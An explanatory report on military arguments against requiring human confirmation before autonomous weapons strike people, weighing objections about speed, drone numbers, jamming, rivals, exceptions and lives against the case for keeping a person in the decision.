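# Military objections to requiring human confirmation of strikes on people

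## What a confirmation rule requires

A confirmation rule requires a person to approve a strike on a particular person, or on an identified group of people, before a weapon applies force. Some states and campaign groups want international law to include one. They fear weapons that find people by camera and kill them with nobody checking the picture first. Military critics answer that an army that has to wait for approval will lose to one that does not. How much the rule would hinder an army depends on what it covers. It covers less than its name may suggest, because modern weapons could still do automatically most of what they do automatically now.

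### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the same wording. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood, finds the same idea in publications by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many governments.

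The definition is wide because it sets no threshold of intelligence. It covers a landmine, which explodes under whoever comes along after the person who laid it has left. It also covers the systems armed forces have had for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad for most purposes and note that, on a loose reading, even a propaganda chatbot could qualify. They propose keeping the basic definition neutral between weapons used against people and weapons used against objects, and adding qualifiers when a particular debate requires them. A confirmation rule needs one qualifier, limiting the definition to weapons used against people, since the rule concerns only attacks on people.

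Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave diplomats a way to classify these machines in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Scharre distinguished three things that the word "autonomous" conflates: the machine's intelligence, the task it performs, and its relationship to a person during that task. A toaster and a mine are both very simple automatic devices, but the mine concerns diplomats because of the task it performs.

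For the relation between person and machine, Scharre used three phrases:

- With a person *in the loop*, the machine does some of the work, then stops and waits for approval before it continues.
- With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts without waiting, but the person can stop it.
- With a person *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody has a chance to intervene.

These phrases apply to each task separately. A drone can fly its route with nobody in the loop and still need a person's approval before it shoots. A weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous under the definition above, because it will attack if the person does nothing. A confirmation rule requires a person in the loop for one task, the choice of whom to attack.

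Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, objected in War on the Rocks in 2025 that talk of loops suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. That is a fair complaint about the vocabulary, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in the air. But a confirmation rule requires only one human decision, at one point.

### One attack, step by step

For example, a drone carrying a small guided missile might fly over a line of trees where enemy infantry may be hiding. An attack would have seven steps.

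1. Detect: the drone's heat camera picks up a warm shape against cold ground.
2. Classify: software compares the shape with stored profiles and labels it, say, as a person with a rifle.
3. Aim: the software follows the shape as it moves and works out where the missile has to go.
4. Decide: a person or a program settles that this particular target will come under attack.
5. Release: the missile leaves the drone.
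6. Fly: the missile covers the distance, perhaps correcting its course on the way.
7. Hit.

In an autonomous weapon, all seven run without a break. Maya Brehm describes the process in *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors collect data, algorithms match the data to prewritten profiles, and the weapon applies force without a human evaluating the data first. The software cannot test directly whether someone is an enemy soldier, so the profiles consist of things that tend to go with being one, such as contours, features or gestures. Brehm calls these "proxy indicators".

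A confirmation rule inserts a pause at step four. The drone sends its picture to an operator and fires only if the operator approves. The other six steps can remain automatic, and many already were when Scharre spoke in 2015. The CNAS statement lists identifying possible targets, tracking them, timing the shot and homing in as jobs that armed forces had given to machines. It also notes that "fire and forget" missiles and torpedoes, which nobody can control after launch, had been in use for more than 70 years. The Department of Defense likewise classes a weapon as only "semi-autonomous" if an operator keeps the choice of targets, even where software finds them, ranks them and provides terminal guidance. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a munition through its last stretch, and it is compatible with confirmation because a person has already chosen the target.

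The order of the steps can vary with the weapon. A loitering munition is a drone that is itself the warhead. Its crew launches it before anyone has found a target, and it circles until one appears. The pause for confirmation therefore comes after release, in mid-flight, just before the final dive. The operator needs a working radio link at that moment, whereas an operator who picks a target before launching an ordinary missile needs no link after launch.

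Some homing missiles fall between the two. The crew fires the missile towards a place where they have seen the target, and its seeker locks on only during the flight. The Department of Defense accepts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. That condition is reasonable for a ship on open water but much harder to meet for one man in a street, since somebody else can walk into view.

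The pause takes time, and subtraction shows how much an attacker has to spare. The engagement window is the time between a target becoming identifiable and the chance to hit it ending. Slack is what remains of that window after the machine's processing time and the munition's flight time:

slack = engagement window − processing time − flight time

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software needs 2 seconds, the missile flies for 10, and the operator needs 8 to look and approve. A soldier who stays in the open for 40 seconds leaves 28 seconds of slack after the software and missile have used their 12, so the rule doesn't prevent the strike. A soldier visible for 9 seconds escapes even a fully automatic weapon. If the soldier is visible for 15 seconds, there are 3 seconds of slack, so a fully automatic weapon could strike in time, but the operator couldn't approve soon enough. By this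 calculation, the rule prevents a strike only when the slack is greater than zero but shorter than the time the operator needs, including the delay on the radio link.

### What counts as approval

The plainest form is approval of each person: one picture, one decision, one strike.

Group approval is one human decision that covers an identified group of people, such as a squad, instead of one decision for each person. The nearest official equivalent is the Department of Defense's "specific target group", a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The department's examples are all vehicles, vessels or aircraft, but the same distinction can be applied to people. "The six soldiers in that trench" is a group, but "anyone armed in this valley" is a class, so a person who approves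 it has not confirmed a strike on anybody in particular.

But a group of targets may move after a commander approves a strike on it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends drones against a particular formation of tanks its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks individually, and Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. If the drones then hit something unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first target is responsible.

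The difficulty is worse with infantry, because soldiers scatter faster than tanks and, once out of sight, are harder to tell from one another or from farmers. A workable rule would have to specify when approval of a group lapses. It could lapse when the drone loses continuous track of the group, because the software would then be looking for anyone who resembles the people the operator approved, and so would again be targeting a class rather than specific people.

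In a looser arrangement, an officer marks a box on the map, sets a time limit, such as two hours, and lets the weapon attack anyone inside the box who fits the profile, while an operator watches and can call off a strike. This does involve human judgment. Horowitz, in War on the Rocks, emphasises the role of the accountable person who authorises force before the weapon is sent out. The limits can also be binding. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the intended time and area either stop or obtain further input from its operator.

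Approving an area for strikes is not confirmation, because when the officer approves it, nobody has looked at the people whom the weapon will hit, and some of them may not have arrived yet. A veto is not confirmation either, because the strike goes ahead if the operator is busy, asleep or cut off, whereas a confirmation rule would prevent it. Only approving people individually or as a group therefore counts as confirmation. Neither method specifies how long or how carefully the operator must look, which becomes a bigger problem when one operator has dozens of requests on the screen.

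### People and objects

A confirmation rule applies only to anti-personnel strikes, which are attacks whose intended target is one or more people. It does not cover anti-materiel strikes, whose intended target is an object such as a vehicle, missile, drone or building, even if people are inside or near it.

A rule requiring human confirmation of strikes on people would not affect automatic defence against missiles, rockets and drones. According to Scharre's CNAS statement, at least 30 countries in 2015 had air defences, or protective systems on ground vehicles, that could fire by themselves at incoming weapons with a person on the loop, because the speed and volume of such attacks would overwhelm human operators. Those systems fire at objects, so they could keep their automatic modes, as could a gun that shoots down attack drones. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment"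 and not for a person in the loop. It already makes a related distinction by exempting some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, provided they engage only materiel targets.

Weapons law has previously distinguished between weapons used against people and those used against objects. Brehm's note for Article 36 cites the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and the separate treatment of anti-personnel mines. It also cites a German army position paper of October 2019, which singled out autonomous weapons meant primarily for use against people and left out those meant for use against projectiles, aircraft, tanks or ships. Brehm wants a prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons but thinks it is not enough by itself, partly because, as the ICRC has pointed out, weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside them and nearby.

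The distinction between people and objects causes the most trouble with crewed vehicles. A tank is an object, so an autonomous weapon could destroy it and everyone in it without human confirmation. If the crew climbed out and ran, the same weapon would need confirmation to fire at them. Many people will find that odd, especially when the vehicle is small. A lorry full of troops is still recognisably a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that a weapon fired at a soldier on a motorcycle is aimed at the motorcycle.

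Drones flying beside infantry raise a different problem. Suppose a squad walks with a small drone hovering just overhead, and the other side has an automatic gun that fires at drones. The gun's intended target is an object, but the same burst may kill the soldiers below. If the gun's owners only want to destroy the drone, this is an anti-materiel strike that endangers people, and the ordinary law on incidental harm covers any civilians among them. If the owners have noticed that drones of this sort always have infantry underneath, and have set the gun to fire low, they are using the drone as a proxy for targeting people. A weapon programmed to attack rifles or radios would avoid the confirmation requirement in the same way.

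Defining the rule by a strike's likely effect instead of its intended target would close these loopholes. But the rule would then also cover strikes on nearly every tank, ship and occupied building. It might cover air defence too, because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, debris from an intercepted target can kill people when it falls on an inhabited area. Defining the rule by intended target keeps it narrow but leaves some borderline cases hard to settle.

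### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

The laws of war allow attacks on enemy fighters but protect civilians and any fighters who are unconscious, too badly wounded to defend themselves, or clearly trying to surrender. An attacker must do everything feasible to check whether a person is protected, and in case of doubt must presume that they are. Brehm, in the Article 36 note, doubts that software can make these judgments from sensor data because they depend heavily on circumstances; detecting a firearm, for instance, does not establish whether the person holding it is a lawful target.

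UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric went further in a joint statement of August 2026, calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the two organisations want a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot predict. The first prohibition is much the same as a confirmation rule, because if no weapon may select a human target by itself, a person has to do it.

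Scharre's CNAS statement gave three reasons why armed forces might want to take people out of this decision anyway: speed, the loss of communications, and fear that others will do it first. It also mentioned the volume of attacks under speed, but this report treats volume separately, so there are four military objections to confirmation.

Military critics of a confirmation rule argue that there may be too little time for any human decision, so the target escapes or shoots first. In a saturation attack, where a defender faces more simultaneous threats than it can process or shoot at, requests for approval could pile up faster than operators can answer them. An attacker using a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, could face the same backlog. Critics also point to the lost link, when jamming, terrain or damage cuts communication between a weapon and its operator. A drone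 that needs approval to strike must then give up the attack. They also warn that adversaries who reject the rule would be able to strike faster and more often than those who follow it. The UN talks offer no early protection against that. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that in November 2026 governments gave their experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

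## The military case against the rule

Most of the people who say armies can't wait for human approval are American. They include officers, Pentagon officials, war-college professors and an investor in weapons companies. Their arguments build on the three reasons Scharre gave in 2015: speed, lost communications and fear of rivals. In the CNAS statement, Scharre noted that no country had yet said it was building autonomous weapons. He expected them to appear first in places with few civilians, such as the air, the deep sea and space. Cheap drones have since added a fourth reason. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many at once as it has pilots on duty.

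Few of these critics have a confirmation rule in particular in mind. They are attacking a ban on autonomous weapons of every kind, or the general promise to keep a person in the loop, and both reach much further than a rule about strikes on people. So it matters whether their examples are about soldiers or about missiles. Assembled from their separate writings and put as strongly as possible, the case goes like this:

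1. Fighting is speeding up, and a side whose weapons wait for a person will often lose to a side whose weapons don't, even if the person decides better.
2. People can make only so many decisions in an hour, so a force that needs approval for each strike can't use drones in the numbers it could afford to buy.
3. Enemies will jam radio links, and a drone that needs approval in flight can't attack without one.
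4. Some enemies will let their machines strike without approval, whatever anyone else promises.
5. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which waiting would be disastrous, so a rule with exceptions fails too.
6. Losing a war, or fighting it badly, costs more lives than human approval would save.

Conclusion: a state should not bind itself to a confirmation rule.

Speed, numbers and jamming are separate reasons to expect military losses, so refuting one still leaves the other two to answer. The claim about enemies is needed to show that the losses would be a disadvantage, because a handicap that both sides share need not change who wins. The claim about exceptions rules out the obvious compromise of keeping the rule but allowing exceptions. The sixth premise often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like it, because a rule can cause military losses and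 still be worth having.

### 1. Speed

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre repeated the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast and described the danger as an arms race in speed, in which armies automate to keep up even if they are uncomfortable with the machines.

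The objection that human confirmation takes too long is hard to dismiss because it applies even if a person chooses better than the software. If an enemy machine fires two seconds before a soldier would have made the right choice, the soldier never gets to make it.

Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) quotes Work asking "at what point is the human an impediment?" The surrounding examples are missiles that fly a mile per second, self-directed drone swarms and computers attacking one another. Work did give one example about people in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their coming on the radio, which is fast for artillery but still a matter of minutes rather than seconds.

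Frank Kendall went further than Work, who believed that people and machines together would beat machines alone. Kendall worried that this was too optimistic. In 2016, as the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, he warned that the country might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control while its adversaries let robots fire on their own, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Army leaders quickly objected that robots with nobody in the loop would shoot civilians. Kendall later became Secretary of the Air Force and said more bluntly, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, quote the remark with approval in *Beyond Belief*. Kendall allowed that a person could watch what the AI was doing, but thought that trying to intervene would lose the fight.

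John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who runs an AI company, gave the fullest picture of such a war in "On Hyperwar", an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* (described in C4ISRNet, 2017). An extract in FORCE, a defence magazine, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the cycle that the fighter pilot John Boyd used to describe combat. Whoever completes the cycle first forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. According to the extract, the cycle would take almost no time without people in it.

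Husain and Allen expect human decisions to dwindle in the vast majority of the processes that war has traditionally required, far beyond the firing of weapons. Their scenes feature swarms of unmanned weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and do not depend on whether the target is a person.

The same reasoning came up in the Pentagon's 2026 quarrel with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the officer, Emil Michael, described on a podcast a case in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might be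 unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that letting a machine fire would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. Speaking to Pirate Wires (2026), Michael also described using an AI-guided laser to shoot down a swarm of hundreds of drones descending at night on a base full of sleeping troops.

In Michael's stories, people are under attack and the machine fires at missiles and drones. A rule requiring human confirmation of strikes on people does not cover that. Most of the examples that support the first premise are of this kind.

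### 2. Numbers

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023) that autonomy is the only practical way to use the thousands of drones he expects to be in the air at any given time. Ukraine had ordered 200,000 drones for delivery that year and had trained 10,000 drone pilots. If those pilots worked in three equal shifts and each flew one drone at a time, about 3,300 drones could be in the air together, however many Ukraine had. Factories could produce drones much faster than schools could train pilots.

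Human control may also limit how well the drones work together. Scharre pointed out on 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software could coordinate an entire swarm without that hierarchy, attacking from several directions and adjusting as the enemy moved. On this view, making each drone wait for human approval before striking would remove much of the reason for having a swarm.

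Hill and Gerras expect the people giving permission for strikes to end up like the two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt in an episode of *I Love Lucy*. The belt speeds up, the women fall behind, and they start hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

In war, the argument runs, sensors and drones would send operators more decisions, and more complicated ones, than they could handle. A queue would form. Each late answer would make the next one more out of date, and the delays would spread to other units that depended on the answers. Operators would then find ways to clear the queue:

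- They might approve recommendations in bundles, and so know less about what each approval covers.
- They might accept whatever the machine recommends without checking it properly.
- They might change the settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them.

An army could keep saying it had a person in the loop while its machines made the decisions. Hill and Gerras think this would be worse than openly handing over control, because the improvised shortcuts would also disrupt a system designed on the assumption that people would follow procedure. Group approval is a kind of bundling, so this criticism applies to it if the groups are too large for an operator to examine.

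The objectors' evidence comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that however many targets the officers dealt with, 36,000 more were waiting. Lavender is the most relevant example in the case because it picked out people. But the officers described careless approval, and didn't say that targets had escaped while they were deciding.

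In *Letting Go of the Loop*, Heins (2018), a US Air Force major writing at the Naval War College, put the cost of a thousand small drones at around $1.5 million. In January 2018, 13 drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and three of them exploded on hitting the ground despite the defences. If the same share got through in an attack by 1,300 drones, there would be 300 explosions. Heins imagines such a swarm damaging every aircraft on a carrier, destroying a convoy or tormenting an invading land force, so the examples for the second premise include attacks on people as well as objects.

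For years the United States used drones to hunt individuals, in missions that took days or weeks and left time for analysts, senior officers and usually lawyers to weigh in. Hammes concedes that refusing to use autonomous weapons was, and will remain, right in those conditions. The Atlantic Council article is about a different kind of war, with hundreds of drones in use at a time.

### 3. Jamming

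Heins objected that human supervision requires a control channel, which an enemy can jam, hack or use to track the aircraft. Any war against a comparably equipped enemy would involve a fight over the radio spectrum, so a weapon that depended on the channel for approval would be weakest in the wars that mattered most.

Heins wanted to replace the channel with "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what the commander intends and trusting them to act on it when they can't get in touch. A drone would receive its instructions before take-off and might carry a passive antenna to receive an abort code. With the antenna, people could stop an attack if the code got through, but the drone would attack without waiting for approval.

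Hammes draws the same conclusion from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam drones and Ukraine was trying to make its own more autonomous in response. Hammes thinks the logical end of that contest is a drone that has no radio link to a pilot and doesn't need satellite navigation.

Some supporters of human control accept much of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants US law to guarantee a minimum of human involvement in lethal strikes, but it calls lost communications the strongest operational reason for autonomy, because a drone that can't act alone goes inert when its link breaks. The group adds that a broken link leaves nobody able to stop the drone if it makes a mistake.

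Most of the examples given for this premise do not specify whether the target is a person or an object. In 2015 Scharre spoke of hunting "mobile targets", which could be missile launchers or people. Ukraine's drones attack both soldiers and vehicles, but Hammes does not distinguish between them. Many of the autonomous weapons that Hammes lists as already in service are for use against objects, such as anti-ship missiles and a seabed mine that launches a torpedo at submarines. The exception is the anti-personnel landmine, which is used against people.

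### 4. Enemies who don't wait

Heins says explicitly that the fourth premise concerns killing people. Many commanders would balk at automating that decision, Heins argues, but a side that was otherwise losing would find the gain in speed too tempting. The United States would then have "no choice" but to automate as well, or risk losing the engagement.

Hill and Gerras give three reasons to expect this of Russia and China. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could stand in for missing recruits. Their rulers have reason to fear coups by their own armies, and drones would not take part in one. Both countries also fear falling behind the United States. Work had made a similar point while still in office, the Daily Herald reported. He said authoritarian governments might like independent weapons because they concentrate the power to act in a few leaders. In the same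 remarks, he said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine.

Slashdot reported that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in the weapons company Anduril, told an audience in 2024 to imagine that China had embraced AI weapons while Americans had to "press the button every time it fires". Lonsdale objected to rigid rules written by officials who had never had to fight under them.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela of the US military academy at West Point argue that a treaty would not help. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, they say that a ban binds only the states that join it, and that many of the states investing most in autonomous weapons would stay out. Law-abiding countries would then give up technology that could decide a future war, while others kept it.

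These predictions are more confident than the evidence about rivals' intentions supports. Heins reports that Russia declared in 2017 that it would disregard any UN ban. China called for a ban in 2016 but later favoured "responsible use". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, found that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI. Not signing shows that a government wants to keep its options open, but not that it has decided to let machines kill people without human confirmation.

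### 5. Exceptions

If waiting for approval is dangerous only in certain situations, a rule could exempt them. By Michael's account in SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered such exceptions during negotiations, one after he raised the hypersonic missile and another after he raised the drone swarm. He replied that exceptions don't work, because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception a department of three million people needed. Anthropic disputes his version of the talks.

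Every case Michael named involves shooting at an object, but the reasoning would apply equally to strikes on people. Someone drafting a confirmation rule today can't foresee every battle an army will fight under it. Michael also objected to having to ask a private company for permission in each new case. That objection is specific to a contract, because a government that joined a treaty would have helped write the exceptions. Anthropic's stated reason was that today's AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a narrower position than saying people must always decide.

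### 6. Lives

Hammes argues that it is deeply unethical for a government to send its citizens to war without the weapons to win, and that refusing autonomy in a major war would lead to many deaths, both civilian and military. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American airpower think tank, likewise says most proposed restrictions are well-intentioned but likely to put more lives at risk.

Heins opens with an 1893 battle in what is now Zimbabwe, in which thousands of Matabele attacked 300 police armed with five machine guns. About 2,000 Matabele died before the rest retreated, while the police lost five men. The example concerns people and shows what can happen to the side without the new weapon. But the police aimed the guns themselves, so it is evidence about firepower, not about taking people out of the decision to fire.

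Some critics also expect machines to spare more civilians than people do. Nasu and Korpela, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, suggest that drones in a swarm could compare what their sensors detect and suspend an attack if civilians appeared. The drones could also use smaller explosive charges because they get close. Hill and Gerras think an AI designed to account for risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI that only gives advice. They cite an experiment in which people rated a job applicant as less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected the applicant. Hiring is very different from targeting, but an operator who approves names from a computer's list may be affected in the same way.

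### What the critics want instead

Nasu and Korpela want no new treaty. They say that the law already forbids autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they deploy.

Hill and Gerras want the United States to lead in building AI that can make lethal decisions while also pursuing arms control. They doubt that any agreement would stop such systems, but hope that one could prevent a ruinous arms race and keep weapons without safety controls from spreading.

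Heins ends, unexpectedly, by recommending that the United States support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The United States would keep developing the technology and hold it in reserve against any country that broke the agreement. The ban would be stricter than a confirmation rule for attacks, because it would cover strikes on tanks and ships as well as on people, but looser for defence. South Korea guards its border with North Korea with guns that can reportedly kill people automatically, although it does not appear to use them that way regularly. Heins counts those guns as defensive, so the ban would allow them to fire without human confirmation.

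## The case that strikes on people can wait for a human

Nasu and Korpela, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, complain that many arguments for banning autonomous weapons are "devoid of practical and operational considerations". That is a fair description of much campaign writing, which is mostly about law and morality. But there is also a military argument for human confirmation. Missiles and rockets arrive too fast for anyone to think, so armed forces built defences that fire by themselves. Soldiers on foot are slow, and an attacker has often been watching them for a while before firing. Lack of time, the main reason for taking the human out, is therefore weakest as a reason when the target is a person.

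Scharre made most of this argument in a 2018 book. Others who want a special rule for strikes on people tend to make one part of it, or have reasons unrelated to time.

### Why defences fire by themselves

In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Frank Sauer (2016) explains automatic defences much as Scharre did in 2015, saying that incoming missiles and shells can leave no time for a human decision. Sauer is a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich and belongs to a group that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. His examples are Phalanx, which protects navy ships, and Israel's Iron Dome. Both are mounted on the ground, a ship or a trailer and repeat a few programmed actions within tight limits. Sauer thinks a treaty could reasonably exempt them, provided they exist only to protect human life and fire only at incoming munitions.

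But armed forces have also automated for reasons other than speed. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, describes the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo of 1943 that used microphones to home in on German submarines. Submarines are much slower than missiles. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that selects and attacks radars without supervision, and many radars don't move.

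So defenders of the requirement can't claim that armies automate only when the target is too fast for people. They can claim that when speed was the reason, the target was a missile, a rocket or a shell, and that weapons automated for other reasons were still usually aimed at objects. The anti-personnel mine is the big exception, but speed wasn't the reason for making it automatic.

### Scharre's version

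In 2018 Scharre compared a ban on all fully autonomous weapons with a ban on those that target people. He thought the narrower ban was more likely to last, partly because armed forces would give up much less. Their two main reasons for removing the operator are speed and lost communications. Scharre argued that neither generally applies when the target is a person.

On speed, he pointed out that a warship needs an automatic mode because an enemy can fire many fast missiles at it at once. Infantry face no equivalent threat, because charging a defended position in waves has not been effective since the invention of the machine gun. The 1893 battle that Heins uses to show the danger of lacking a new weapon fits this point rather well, since a few hundred police stopped thousands of attackers with guns that people aimed.

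Scharre also considered the South Korean border guns and estimated that keeping a person in the loop would add about half a second, which he thought hardly mattered. That estimate favors his side. In half a second, an operator who has already made up their mind can press a button, but can't study a picture and decide whether the man in it is surrendering.

Scharre expected the fight over radio links to come early in a war, when armed forces would be attacking radars, missile launchers, aircraft and ships. He thought the links would matter less by the time they began attacking people. If an army wanted to kill a particular person, such as a terrorist leader, somebody would be choosing the target anyway.

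The war in Ukraine has undermined this part of the argument. Scharre's article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, in Foreign Affairs (2024), describes the same contest between drones and jammers that Hammes does, and calls autonomous drones valuable for the same reason. So jamming was still a problem for drones that hunt infantry two years into the full-scale war. Scharre's reason for dismissing lost links therefore no longer holds, though the point about speed does, because jamming doesn't change how fast soldiers move.

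In the 2024 article, Scharre still recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and says the harm they could do "far exceeds their military value". But his reasons differ from the 2018 argument. He now writes that software would struggle to tell a fighter with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land, or a real surrender from a fake one, and he doesn't mention time. He also weighs military value against harm, so his conclusion could hold even if the weapons were very useful.

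Military value matters because governments rarely give up weapons they think they need. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Lamberth, reviews past attempts to restrict weapons and finds that military value is the most important factor in whether states want a restriction. States weigh that value against how horrible they think the weapon is. Nuclear weapons are worse than gas by almost any measure, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, so the nuclear powers have kept them. Most states have given up gas, even though it is useful for forcing enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight.

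Scharre and Lamberth's history suggests that a rule against anti-personnel autonomy has a fair chance of succeeding if such autonomy has low military value. They do not say that it does, so a defender of the rule has to rely on Scharre's 2018 argument for that, including the part that the war in Ukraine has weakened.

### Slow targets and short chances

None of these authors says outright that soldiers are slow and usually under observation before an attack. Scharre comes closest, but he is writing about massed charges, not one man crossing a field. So the premise, which is less obvious than it looks, needs its own defence.

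A slow target can still leave little time to strike. A soldier sprinting at five metres a second is about 300 times slower than the missiles in Work's example, which fly a mile a second, but may need only two seconds to get behind a wall.

Missile defense and strikes on people differ more reliably in what happens when approval comes late. If a ship's crew takes too long to approve an interception, the missile hits the ship. When a drone operator takes too long to approve a strike on a soldier, the soldier may get behind a wall, but the drone can often wait for him to come out, or another can return later. Missing the opportunity is a real loss for the attacker, but nobody on the attacker's side dies because of the delay. The exception is when the soldier is about to shoot, because a delay can then get someone on that side killed.

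Observation helps because the operator can decide before the last moment. If a drone has followed a squad for ten minutes, its operator has had that long to look at them and can approve a strike on the group before the best moment to strike arrives. Hammes concedes this for the long American hunts for individuals, but not for a large war. In a large war, an army might have drones over every trench and so watch people for longer, or it might have so many people in view that nobody was really looking at any of them.

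### Defenders with other reasons

The best-known supporters of a rule about strikes on people argue for it on other grounds. Human Rights Watch (2021), in a paper written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It gives legal, ethical, accountability and security reasons. One is that fighters often wear no uniform, so an attacker may have to judge a person's intentions from their tone of voice or body language. The paper reports that the ICRC was proposing a similar framework in 2021.

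The ICRC had been moving that way for some time. Article 36 quotes its earlier suggestion that concerns about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether. Brehm's own argument in that note would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. Someone who decides on an attack can choose not to kill a person who fits the description of a lawful target, and Brehm thinks it unacceptable to give up that choice in advance by writing the decision into an algorithm.

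Arguments of this kind would hold even if requiring human confirmation caused a military to lose battles, so they can't show that it wouldn't. They are relevant to whether a military loss would be worth accepting.

According to Article 36, the German army paper of 2019 suggests that prohibiting lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough to prevent undesirable weapons. Article 36 doesn't attribute to the paper any claim that strikes on people can wait for a human, though such a claim would carry more weight coming from people who would have to fight under the rule. The paper also leaves out weapons that serve several purposes. A drone that can hit a lorry can usually hit a person too, so an army could accept the prohibition and keep most of what it wanted.

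Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has lobbied diplomats for a ban, nearly contradicts Scharre. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell sets antimissile defences aside because they target missiles, not humans. He worries about how well weapons that do target humans might work. A drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive. He imagines a million of them in one shipping container, all sent out together because nobody has to supervise each one, and calls them cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction.

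Scharre and Russell can both be right, because a weapon may add little to an army's ability to win battles and still be very good at killing the men of a city. Hill and Gerras treat the operator's slowness as the great defect of human approval, but if somebody had to approve each of a million strikes, that slowness would keep the attack Russell describes from happening all at once. People planning such an attack would ignore a rule about approval, though. Preventing a massacre would mean restricting the manufacture of the weapons, which a confirmation rule does not do by itself.

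Russell argues from military self-interest because he doubted that moral appeals would move the governments that matter. His precedent is biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these weapons would become cheap and widespread once perfected. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. On this reasoning, a powerful country can gain by giving up a weapon that works if the weapon would work just as well for everyone else.

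### What the defenders concede

Sauer accepts that autonomy has military value. In the 2021 article, he writes that removing the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response gives a key tactical advantage, and that the prospect of attacking at machine speed is arguably the main motive for autonomy. He adds that states could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons, but can't replace autonomy this way. He supports regulation because he thinks the risks outweigh the military benefits, and he worries about accidental escalation and the dignity of the people killed. In the 2016 article, he also mentions that machines could kill their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armies a selfish reason to keep people involved.

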